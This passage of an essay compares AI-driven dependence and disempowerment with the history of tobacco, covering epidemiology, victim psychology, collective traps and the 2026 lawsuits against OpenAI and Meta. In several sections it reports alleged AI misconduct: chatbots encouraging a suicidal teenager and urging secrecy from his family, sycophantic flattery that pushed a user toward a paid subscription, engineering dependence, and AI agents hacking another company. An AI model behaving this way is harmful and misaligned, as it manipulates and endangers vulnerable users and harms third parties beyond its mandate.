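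An organisation could count how often its staff overrule the AI and whether their decisions stand. Staff also overrule an AI less often when it is good, so the count is useful only alongside a test of whether they catch planted errors. Staff could also work without AI for a day to see which tasks they can no longer do. For a whole society, two indicators are the share of income that goes to workers and the share of government revenue that depends on their work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments will listen less to their citizens as these shares fall. Political scientists can test that by checking how often policy changes after public opinion does, although by then people's opinions may come partly from AI.

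None of these figures measures influence directly, and governments would probably disagree about which of them mattered. But most are cheap to collect, and nobody can go back and collect them once the change has happened. Doll and Hill could still find men who had never smoked, 27 of the 649 in their comparison group. A city that wants to know in 2036 whether its tenants have lost their influence needs to start counting successful complaints now, while clerks still answer some of the complaints tenants make.

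## Showing who is hurt

Even if the city counts its tenants' complaints and finds 15 fewer reversals in every 100, it won't know which 15 tenants would have won if a clerk had handled their case. This leads to another objection to the tobacco comparison, which is that gradual disempowerment seems to hurt nobody in particular, whereas smoking killed people whose families could name them.

For a long time, though, nobody could say for certain whom smoking had killed. Researchers knew it had victims only because smokers died at a higher rate than nonsmokers, so these were statistical victims rather than identified people with names and stories.

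In Doll and Hill's study of British doctors, the heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at about 24 times the rate of non-smokers. A few of those who died would have died of it even if they had never smoked. If smoking multiplies a risk by *R*, the share of smokers' cases that would not have happened without smoking is (*R* − 1) / *R*. That is 96% for the heaviest smokers and about 85% for men who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day. No pathologist in the 1950s could tell from a light smoker's tumour whether he would have developed it without smoking.

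Smoking accounts for a smaller share of smokers' cases when many non-smokers also get the disease. If smoking doubles a man's risk of a heart attack, it accounts for half of smokers' heart attacks, and a widow cannot know whether it caused her husband's. People blame cigarettes for a smoker's death from lung cancer because smoking very probably caused it, even though no one has traced the cause in his case.

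Someone who had lost a skill to AI would be much harder to pick out. In the earlier example, 20% of people without a chatbot misread an official letter, compared with 24% of chatbot users. *R* is then only 1.2, and the chatbot accounts for one in six of the users' mistakes. A user who lost her flat after misreading a letter would probably have misread it without the chatbot too.

### Whether a name makes people care

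In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that a great many people would send small donations for a six-year-old girl's operation, but that few would give money on hearing that hospitals would get worse without a sales tax and slightly more patients would die. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) gives the real case of Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours at the bottom of a well in Texas in 1987. Americans sent her family more than $700,000. A similar sum spent on preventive care could have saved hundreds of children.

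Jenni and Loewenstein proposed four possible reasons for this. We see an identified victim's face and hear from her parents. She will certainly die without help, whereas a safety measure saves an uncertain number of people. She is already in danger when we decide, so we would feel to blame if we refused. Finally, she is the only member of her group, so saving her would save the whole group.

They gave 127 people short scenarios that tested these reasons one at a time. Describing an accident victim as a young secretary on her way to see her parents did not make people care more about rescuing her. The size of the group at risk mattered most. About half of the participants thought it more important to save all 25 people who die each year at one road junction than 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads, and few thought the reverse. Certainty mattered only when people did not see the two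 versions of a scenario side by side.

By this account, a harm spread thinly across a country will attract little concern even if campaigners find a moving case. They might do better to present the harm within a smaller group, since fifteen lost appeals at one housing office sound worse than fifteen across the country.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, suspected that identifying a victim also mattered in itself, and they tested the weakest form of identification they could devise. Each of 76 students received $10, and half then lost it in a draw. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, and drew that person's number either just before or just after deciding how much to give. The number was all they ever learned about the person. Those who drew it first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12. In a second experiment,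 234 people in Pittsburgh could donate up to $5 towards a house for a poor family. They gave $2.93 if the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it had not, though nobody learned which family it was.

Larger experiments have not confirmed this. Vu, Molho and colleagues (2024), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, tested 3,671 people who could give up some money to help a child in need. When participants knew what their choice would do for the child, they were no more generous if the researchers had already picked the child. Seeing the child's name, age and photograph did not make them more generous either.

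Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported in *Sympathy and callousness* that people who learned about the bias toward identified victims gave less to those victims and no more to statistical ones. But FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat their work, which found no difference in giving between the two kinds of victim, so there may have been no bias to correct.

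So naming a victim probably has little effect on what a stranger does with five dollars. The effect may be different in public life. The researchers made sure that everyone read about a victim, identified or not, whereas outside the laboratory, television crews can film a well in Texas but not a slight rise in preventable deaths. Jessica McClure's family may have received so much mainly because so many people had heard of her.

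### How smoking became a harm to others

As long as smokers seemed to risk only their own health, they could appeal to Mill's harm principle. That defence weakened in January 1981, when the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study of smokers' wives.

Japan was a good place to look for such an effect because as many as 84% of Japanese men smoked in 1966 (Akiba and Kinjo, 2020, *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*), and many of them had non-smoking wives. In late 1965, Hirayama's team surveyed about 95% of residents aged 40 or older in 29 health districts, mostly by sending nurses and midwives to their homes. *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer* (Hirayama, 1981) reports on 91,540 non-smoking wives followed for 14 years. Wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of wives of non-smokers, and the risk rose with the amount the husband smoked.

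The tobacco industry set out to discredit Hirayama. Hong and Bero's *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* documents its attempts to produce a credible rival study, and SourceWatch's *Takeshi Hirayama* describes a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign against his paper. Other early results were less clear. A Greek team also found a raised risk in 1981, but an American study found one small enough to be due to chance.

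Another respectable scientific objection was that smokers tend to marry smokers, and some women who told a nurse that they didn't smoke may have smoked in secret or in the past. Suppose that second-hand smoke is harmless and that smoking multiplies a woman's risk by ten. Suppose also that, among wives who say they don't smoke, 5% of those married to smokers do, compared with 1% of the others. Relative to a non-smoker's risk, the average is 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 for the smokers' wives and 0.99 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 for the others. The smokers' wives would appear to have a 33% higher risk because of a few false answers.

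Researchers were finding an effect of just that size. The 1986 article *Passive smoking* put the increase at 20 to 50% and discussed this bias, but it also described one in the opposite direction. Everyone breathed some tobacco smoke then, including the comparison group, so the studies could have understated the danger. Researchers who want to compare tenants within an automated city face the same difficulty.

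Cotinine tests helped to settle the matter. The body makes cotinine from nicotine, and it shows up in saliva and urine, so researchers could check whether people who claimed not to smoke were telling the truth. Too few were lying to explain the extra cancers. More than 50 further studies supported the link, and Akiba and Kinjo cite a pooled estimate for Japan of a 28% higher risk.

The Surgeon General's 1986 report, *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Smoking*, concluded that other people's smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy non-smokers. It also found that children whose parents smoked had more respiratory infections, and that separating smokers from non-smokers within the same air space reduced exposure but did not eliminate it.

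A 28% increase in risk is much smaller than the increase smokers face. By the formula above, a husband's smoke would account for only about 22% of lung cancers among smokers' wives. But the wives had not chosen the risk, and neither had people who worked in smoky rooms, so supporters of smoke-free laws no longer had to argue that smokers misjudged their own interests.

### The flight attendant and the waitress

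Flight attendants worked for hours in sealed cabins where the no-smoking section might begin one row behind the last smoker. Norma Broin, an American flight attendant who had never smoked, learned in 1989, at age 32, that she had lung cancer. The flight attendants' lawsuit against the tobacco companies was later named after her.

Heather Crowe had waited tables in Ottawa for about forty years and had never smoked when doctors found her lung cancer in 2002. She appeared in a national television campaign and told viewers that the air where she worked had been blue with smoke. She spent much of the time before her death in 2006 travelling across Canada to ask politicians to protect other workers.

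Nobody could prove that smoke had caused either woman's cancer, since people who have hardly ever been near a smoker sometimes get the disease too. But both women had breathed far more smoke than most smokers' wives, so the odds that it was the cause were higher than 22%. Crowe was a fair example because of the research published before anyone had heard of her. Without it, her story would have been moving but weak evidence, like that of a man who blames his tumour on the power line behind his house.

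### Deaths after long conversations with chatbots

Some victims of AI are already known by name. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges in her lawsuit that he grew attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, that it held romantic and sexual conversations with him, and that he withdrew from his family and from activities he had enjoyed. She also alleges that, shortly before he died, it urged him to come home to it.

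Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to his parents, he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and within months was confiding in it about wanting to die. They allege that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and offered to help him write a farewell note. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he got around its safeguards, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used the chatbot.

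In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, an interview with Frances (2026), the psychiatrist Joe Pierre says there were at least ten such lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI's maker by the end of 2025. They concerned six adults and four minors, seven of whom had killed themselves. Joe Simpson, another psychiatrist in the interview, expects the companies to argue that very heavy use was a symptom of an existing illness. Researchers who study cannabis and psychosis have had the same argument about cause and effect for years.

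Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some will die by suicide after using one even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. Only a comparison of suicide rates could show how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent. For smoking, comparisons of death rates came before the famous cases. But a chat transcript can reveal more about one death than a tumour can. If a chatbot did discourage a boy from turning to his mother, people can judge that to be wrong without knowing any rates.

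These deaths illustrate acute harm. The families complain that a chatbot behaved terribly towards a vulnerable person over months, and a better chatbot would not have done what they describe. The tenant's chatbot, by contrast, is polite and accurate and answers every letter, and she depends on it more each year because it works so well. Making chatbots safe for a suicidal teenager would not reduce her dependence.

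### Whether acute cases help with the slower problem

Attention to the deaths has already had effects beyond suicide. Parents testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025, and legislators have since proposed or passed limits on minors' use of chatbots. Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations in November 2025. A teenager who can't keep an AI companion is less likely to reach adulthood with the habit of confiding in one. Lawsuits may also reveal what companies know about how attached their users become, which would help researchers who study users whose lives aren't at risk.

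But identified victims can also draw resources away from everyone else. Small (2010) argues that money often goes to one identifiable person when it could have saved more lives if spread among many. The failed experiments cast doubt on whether individual donors have this bias. Even so, legislators have limited time, and they may think they have dealt with AI once they have passed a law on companion chatbots.

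Cigarettes also killed people suddenly. For years, house fires that started when smokers fell asleep killed hundreds of Americans annually. In 2004, American states began to require cigarettes that tend to go out when nobody is puffing on them. The change was worth making, but these cigarettes are just as bad for the lungs. Similarly, a chatbot could handle a crisis perfectly and still cause slower harms through dependence. Fire-safe cigarettes did little to distract from the larger problem of smoking because by then everyone knew about lung cancer. There is no comparable body of evidence for AI's slower harms.

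People who lose their influence over a decision to a machine can also become identified victims. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because a faulty accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, but the postmasters had an extreme form of the tenant's problem, because the institution believed its computer and nobody with authority would listen to them.

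A trade magazine published several of the postmasters' stories in 2009. Most people in Britain paid no attention until January 2024, when a television drama about the postmasters caused such anger that Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions within five months. But such stories have limits, because a tenant whose complaint is politely and lawfully refused cannot describe an injustice as obvious as a wrongful conviction.

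### A trap made of good decisions

Second-hand smoke hurt people who had never smoked. AI has an equivalent only if one person's use leaves others worse off, which could happen even if every user benefits.

Suppose that 100 people can each adopt an AI tool. It is worth 10 to anyone who adopts it, and each adopter costs every other person 0.2. Perhaps the tool writes such good applications that everyone else's have to be longer. Anyone deciding whether to adopt it faces these results:

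| How many others have adopted it | Her result if she adopts | Her result if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | −10 |
| 99 | −9.8 | −19.8 |

She is 10 better off adopting the tool, whatever others do. But if all 100 people adopt it, each gains 10 and loses 0.2 for each of the 99 other users, or 19.8 in total, which leaves everyone 9.8 worse off than if nobody had it. If a researcher then asked how much she would want for giving up the tool, she would still say 10. The sums that Americans named for a month without generative AI have the same weakness, because they measure what people would lose by giving it up alone.

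This trap differs from second-hand smoke because non-users can reduce their own harm by joining in. In the example, a person who holds out can cut her loss from 19.8 to 9.8 by using the tool. The harm therefore gives non-users a reason to become users, which makes them less likely to organise against the tool. A non-smoking wife could not protect herself by taking up smoking, so she had good reason to want her husband to stop.

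The result depends on the figure of 0.2. If each adopter made everyone else only 0.05 worse off, universal adoption would leave everyone about 5 better off. The break-even point is close to 0.1, and nobody has measured the figure for AI.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a trap of this kind in social media. On average, the American college students they studied would have needed $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave it, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Many students used the apps partly to avoid being the only ones missing out.

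Researchers could ask office workers the same two questions about AI. The accountant who would prefer an office without AI might demand a large sum to be the only one who stops using it, but pay a small sum for everybody to stop. The translator would probably want to keep using AI in both cases, unless her competitors' use of it had driven down her rates.

### When everyone's AI gets worse

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) describe another way sensible choices could leave everyone worse off. Model collapse is the decline in a model's accuracy and variety when developers train it on text that earlier models generated. Each person who publishes AI-written work slightly spoils the training material for future models and has no reason to take that into account.

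In the paper's mathematical model, people work in pairs, and each person chooses to do their share themselves, leave it to AI, or do nothing. In one example, doing the work oneself costs 2 and gives each partner a benefit of 2.25, so two people who both do their share get 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 each. Using AI costs only 1.5. While few people use it, its work is as good as a human's, so an early adopter gets 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.

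Others copy her, and the AI's work gets worse. Once half the population uses it, its contribution is worth only 1.75 to each partner. Using AI then gives a person 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25 from their own share, and working themselves gives them 2.25 − 2 = 0.25, so people are indifferent and adoption stops. But everyone now has an even chance of a partner who hands in the worse work, so the average benefit from a partner has fallen from 2.25 to 2. Each person ends up with a total of 2.25, down from 2.5 before AI arrived, and nobody can do better by being the only one to give up AI.

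Baumann and colleagues prove that this loss always occurs when people would have done the task anyway and quality declines steeply enough that some of them keep doing it themselves. They think journalism and fiction might meet both conditions. Tasks that nobody would otherwise bother with, such as transcribing every meeting, turn out better with AI. But people may get into the habit of using AI for transcripts and carry it over to journalism. When Baumann and colleagues made people use one method for both kinds of task, adding more of the harmless tasks could increase the overall loss.

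None of this is evidence that the loss is happening. The model assumes that AI's work is never better than a person's and gets worse as more people use AI. But real chatbots have improved rapidly while AI-written text has spread across the internet. Developers can filter their training data or keep selling an older model if a new one is worse. The argument about habit is more useful here, because it would also apply if AI harmed users' skills instead of the training data.

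### What non-users have already lost

Some harms to people who don't use AI are well documented. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories for several weeks after receiving hundreds of machine-written ones in a single month. The people who sent them had saved themselves effort, but they made extra work for the magazine's editor and kept writers who had never used a chatbot from submitting their stories.

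AI can also hurt people by putting them under suspicion. A student who wrote her whole essay herself may have to prove it because her classmates used AI. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven programs designed to detect AI writing. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61% of the essays, though they were far more accurate on essays by American schoolchildren.

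Shared knowledge may be shrinking as well. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in places where fewer people could use it. When someone gets an answer in a private chat, the next person with the same problem can't find it. The study is good evidence that people contributed less, but not that programmers who avoid AI now do worse work, since many of the missing questions may have been repetitive.

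The harm to people's relationships is closer to conjecture. In the trial where researchers found people's preferences shifting from human support towards AI, they didn't interview the friends those people might have confided in. No one has shown, either, that citizens who avoid chatbots lose political influence because their neighbours use them.

The tenant's neighbour, who writes his own letters, shows why that last claim is so hard to test. Her use of a chatbot may harm him a little if the office receives so many polished complaints that it takes longer to answer his. The office's own automation, which had nothing to do with her, harmed him much more, so he is less like a smoker's wife than like someone who lives beside a factory.

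## Deciding who is responsible

A man who lives beside a factory can find out who owns it, but the tenant's neighbour would have more trouble finding someone to blame for what happened to his housing office. One company built the AI system, but city officials bought it, the council wanted to save money, and most tenants liked getting answers sooner. Critics of the tobacco comparison can therefore object that cigarettes came from a few companies that lied about them, whereas dependence on AI comes from everyone involved.

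Responsibility in the tobacco case was less clear than this objection suggests. For about forty years after Doll and Hill's first study, American courts treated lung cancer as the smoker's own responsibility. Farmers, shopkeepers and governments also made money from cigarettes, and hardly anyone sued them.

### How blame moved from smokers to companies

In December 1953, the heads of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Scientists had just reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice caused tumours. The executives decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch.

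The tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, and on 4 January 1954 they published a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In this "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", the companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to pay for research into the question. The committee they set up funded real scientists, but much of the money went to general work on cancer that could not show whether cigarettes were dangerous. For decades, the companies cited the unfinished research as a reason to wait.

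Smokers with lung cancer began to sue cigarette companies in 1954, and they lost. The companies argued at first that they could not have foreseen the danger, and later that every smoker knew about it. From 1966, Congress required a health warning on each packet to protect smokers, but the warning also helped the companies in court, where they told juries that anyone who smoked after reading it had accepted the risk.

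Rose Cipollone of New Jersey started smoking at 16 and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury held her 80% responsible but awarded her widower $400,000, the first damages any jury had awarded against a cigarette company over a smoker's death. An appeals court overturned the award, and the family dropped the case in 1992 after almost a decade of litigation. By 1994, smokers and their relatives had brought about 800 suits, and the companies had not paid damages in any of them.

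In May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages of internal papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. A paralegal had copied them while working for the company's lawyers. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The papers damaged the argument that smoking was a personal choice, because a smoker can hardly accept a risk knowingly while a company that knows more about the risk denies it.

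State governments then found a way to avoid that argument. Mississippi sued in the same month to recover what it had spent treating poor smokers. The companies could tell a jury that Cipollone had chosen to smoke, but Mississippi was claiming its own costs and had made no such choice. Florida's legislature passed a law that let the state prove its losses with statistics instead of patient by patient. Minnesota's lawyers forced the companies to hand over about 35 million pages of documents.

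In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, the four largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. (The other four states had already settled.) The companies also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, to close their lobbying group, and to put their documents online.

In August 2006, a court made the finding of wrongdoing that a settlement does not provide. The case was *United States v. Philip Morris*, which the Justice Department had brought under a law against organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the tobacco companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke and their marketing to the young. An appeals court had already ruled that she could not make them give up past profits, so she ordered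 them to publish corrections. The companies appealed over the wording until 2017. Most of the fall in American smoking had happened before the 2006 ruling.

### Farmers, shops and treasuries

From the 1930s until 2004, the American government guaranteed tobacco farmers a minimum price, even after its Surgeon General began telling people not to smoke. In the early 2000s, cigarettes made up about a third of American convenience stores' sales, excluding petrol. A state monopoly made Japan's cigarettes when Hirayama published his study of smokers' wives in 1981, and the finance ministry still owns more than a third of the monopoly's successor. In China, a state-owned company makes over 40% of the world's cigarettes.

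The 1998 settlement gave American states a financial stake in cigarette sales, because the companies' payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes they sell. Some states borrowed against the future payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion over its "light" cigarettes and to deposit a larger sum before it could appeal. The company warned that it might go bankrupt, and dozens of states that had recently sued it asked the court to reduce the deposit.

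Many people profited from tobacco, including farmers who only grew the crop. The manufacturers got most of the blame because they designed the product, knew more about its dangers than anyone else and hid what they knew.

AI money has begun to give governments a similar interest. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI in November, but it may find such a lawsuit harder to bring after ten years of spending the surplus.

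### What developers decide and what others decide

AI developers resemble cigarette manufacturers most in the decisions they alone make. They choose how a chatbot talks, how readily it flatters people, which features are on by default, and what the public learns about its effects.

Flattery is the clearest case of developer responsibility. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised almost anything users wrote, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its testers had felt something was off, but it released the update because the people who tried it liked it. Only OpenAI could have made or reversed that decision. Developers can also fail to discourage disempowering answers even when they don't reward them, as happened with Anthropic's preference model.

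A chatbot's warmth is also a setting, as Kirk and colleagues' trial showed. Defaults matter because most people leave them alone. Florida's Attorney General objects in the *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI that ChatGPT's memory, which stores details from old conversations for use in new ones, was on by default. If a chatbot remembered a tenant's rent dispute, that would be useful to her, but it would also make it harder for her to switch to another chatbot or do without one.

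Other decisions belong to other people, and they often have reasons not to change course alone.

| Decision that deepens dependence | Who makes it | Why they may not reverse it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters people and prompts them to keep talking | The developer | Users may move to a friendlier rival |
| An accountant has to work at the speed that AI allows | Her employer | Other firms would finish sooner |
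| A housing office replaces its clerks | The city | Clerks cost more, and voters want low rents |
| A student pastes her homework into a chatbot | The student | Her classmates would finish sooner and get better marks |

If OpenAI removed all flattery from ChatGPT tomorrow, the accountant's employer would still expect the same speed. Developers influence these decisions too. Florida describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and companies that advertise AI for every task can foresee that employers will expect people to use it. An employer or a city still decides whether to buy AI, and on what terms.

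Courts and tribunals can hold the buyer of an automated system responsible for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. From 2016, Australia's government used an automated scheme to claim back welfare payments. The scheme spread people's yearly earnings evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and then lost her job appeared to have had wages while she was claiming benefits. People blamed the government rather than the computer or the company that had sold it, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel the debts.

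Competition explains much of what developers do, but it does not excuse everything. A cigarette company couldn't have defended its lies by showing that its rivals would have lied anyway. But if a developer must either offer a moderately agreeable chatbot or lose its users to a much more sycophantic one, an order against that developer alone may do little for users.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

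Lawyers first tested the argument about design against social media companies. On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had seriously harmed a young woman's mental health. *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) explains that her lawyers blamed features the companies had built, such as beauty filters and an endless feed, rather than what other people had posted. The jury agreed that the platforms were defective products sold without proper warnings. Both companies defended their products and said they would appeal.

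The lawyers had a practical reason to focus on design. Under Section 230, a US law, websites are generally not liable for what their users post, but a never-ending feed is the company's own work. So are a chatbot's replies, and Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots.

At the trial, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products, an argument Kayser-Bril compares to the cigarette companies' calls for more research. The resemblance doesn't make the argument wrong. Fisher took money from the tobacco industry and still raised an objection that needed an answer. The jury had to decide only what had probably happened to one woman, and its verdict does not show how social media affects the average teenager.

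New Mexico won a larger sum. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, a jury there found that Meta had violated consumer law 75,000 times, and at the state's maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million. Meta was also ordered to pay $567 million to repair the public nuisance it had caused. In American law, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as its health or safety.

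Meta reached a settlement in August 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls it a landmark and suggests it may have encouraged state attorneys general to pursue other technology companies. Arizona's attorney general and 41 others had earlier accused Meta of deliberately building features that addict children (Arizona Attorney General, *Attorney General Mayes and Bipartisan Coalition of Attorneys General Sue Meta*).

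Anyone who wants to repeat this success against chatbots starts with weaker evidence, because many social media users want limits on their own use and nobody has shown that chatbot users do.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Altman personally. Much of the complaint concerns suicides and shootings, but Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people increasingly reliant on it. The chatbot refers to itself as "I", imitates sympathy, rarely tells people no and suggests what to talk about next. Florida claims that longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions.

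Its main example is Allan Brooks, who never finished high school. ChatGPT allegedly convinced him over several weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, and told him he would need a paid subscription to work it out fully. He bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later reviewed the conversations and found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages.

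The alleged motive is plausible but unproven. Subscribers pay OpenAI the same fee however long they talk, and longer conversations use more computing power. The company therefore gains less from long conversations than a social network that shows more advertisements the longer people stay. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some users in early 2026, which strengthens the incentive. Florida also cites a newspaper's analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no, but this proves little without knowing how often yes was the right answer.

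Florida's evidence on thinking skills is weaker still. The state alleges that relying on ChatGPT causes physiological harm, chiefly on the basis of Kosmyna's small study of brain activity. It also cites research by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft in which office workers reported their own mental effort. Bastani's trial with Turkish students would have been better evidence, at least for the claim that people learn less when they rely on AI.

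Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and that their complaints shared large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. They also allege that the company used flattery and imitated emotion to manipulate people and build dependency, and they list damage to critical thinking and poor tax advice among the harms. Most of their examples involve physical harm, such as violence, suicide and dangerous medical advice. The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

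Texas followed on 23 October. A press release from the state's attorney general, reported in Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*, contains nearly the same list of harms as Florida's complaint, including the phrase that users "have lost critical thinking skills". Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion and alleges that OpenAI "deliberately engineered ChatGPT with features designed to hook users" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*, 2026). By then at least twelve states had sued OpenAI, including California, whose suit is about AI agents that hacked another company. Several of the states copied the same text, so the suits are not twelve independent investigations that reached the same result.

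OpenAI rejects the accusations. After the shooting at Florida State University, it called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes (Engadget, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, 2026). It told the eight states that no system is perfect and pointed to protections such as parental controls and break reminders (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). It told Texas that the rules should cover the entire industry and "not just one company" (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*).

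OpenAI has also raised legal defences that could end some cases before a jury hears about dependence. In private suits over the Florida shooting, it argues that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If judges agree, plaintiffs could not use the part of the law that worked against Meta in Los Angeles. A widow in one of those suits is disputing whether OpenAI can claim constitutional free speech protection (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Character.AI tried that defence in an earlier case, and the judge rejected it before the company settled.

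None of the states' allegations had gone to trial by mid-November 2026. OpenAI moved Florida's case to a federal court in July, and the two sides spent the summer arguing over which court should hear it. On 28 September Florida asked a state court for a temporary order against the company. Most of the request concerned children and the development of new models, but WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists one item that bears directly on dependence, a ban on ChatGPT prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. In April a federal judge had let a suit over a murder-suicide continue, but he decided only that it could run alongside a related case in California's courts, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

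### Companies that warn about their own products

Cigarette companies denied for decades that smoking was dangerous. Some AI companies publicise dangers in their own products, and Amodei has warned the industry not to repeat the cigarette makers' silence. Kayser-Bril thinks publicising the dangers is a cleverer way of reaching the same goal. He argues that executives talk about AI destroying civilisation to distract politicians from existing problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only the people who build these systems can control them.

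Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing powerful models, but none of the executives who signed the call paused their own development. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language about existential risk and praising voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry never tried to win favour by exaggerating its own dangers.

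The charge fits Musk well, since he founded an AI company in the same month he called for the pause, but it fits the others less well. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the March letter, and Altman had written in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence might wipe people out. He could not have been distracting anyone from a law the European Union had not yet proposed. Kayser-Bril also has no internal documents like those that confirmed suspicions about the tobacco industry, and concedes that a secret agreement is less likely than executives noticing what worked.

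Candour has also hurt the companies. Florida quotes Altman's calls for slower development to support its request for a court order, and its attorney general describes the request as a rare one that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed". Texas opens its complaint with Altman's old remark that AI would probably end the world but produce great companies in the meantime. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after its agents had misbehaved, which was probably a bigger step than a company would take only for the sake of appearances.

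Some AI companies have been candid even about dependence, whereas Brown & Williamson kept its knowledge about nicotine in a filing cabinet. Oregon quotes Altman as saying that people rely on ChatGPT too much, and that some young people feel unable to make any decision without telling it everything. Anthropic published Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, and Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers learned less with AI. OpenAI helped run the trial in which the heaviest users grew more dependent.

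But companies choose what to publish, and they may have held back studies we don't know about. It is also easier for them to admit that people rely on a product too much than to make people rely on it less. New York's attorney general has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents on how it keeps users engaged, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas about the hacking with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted letters (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). OpenAI says it has been extensively transparent.

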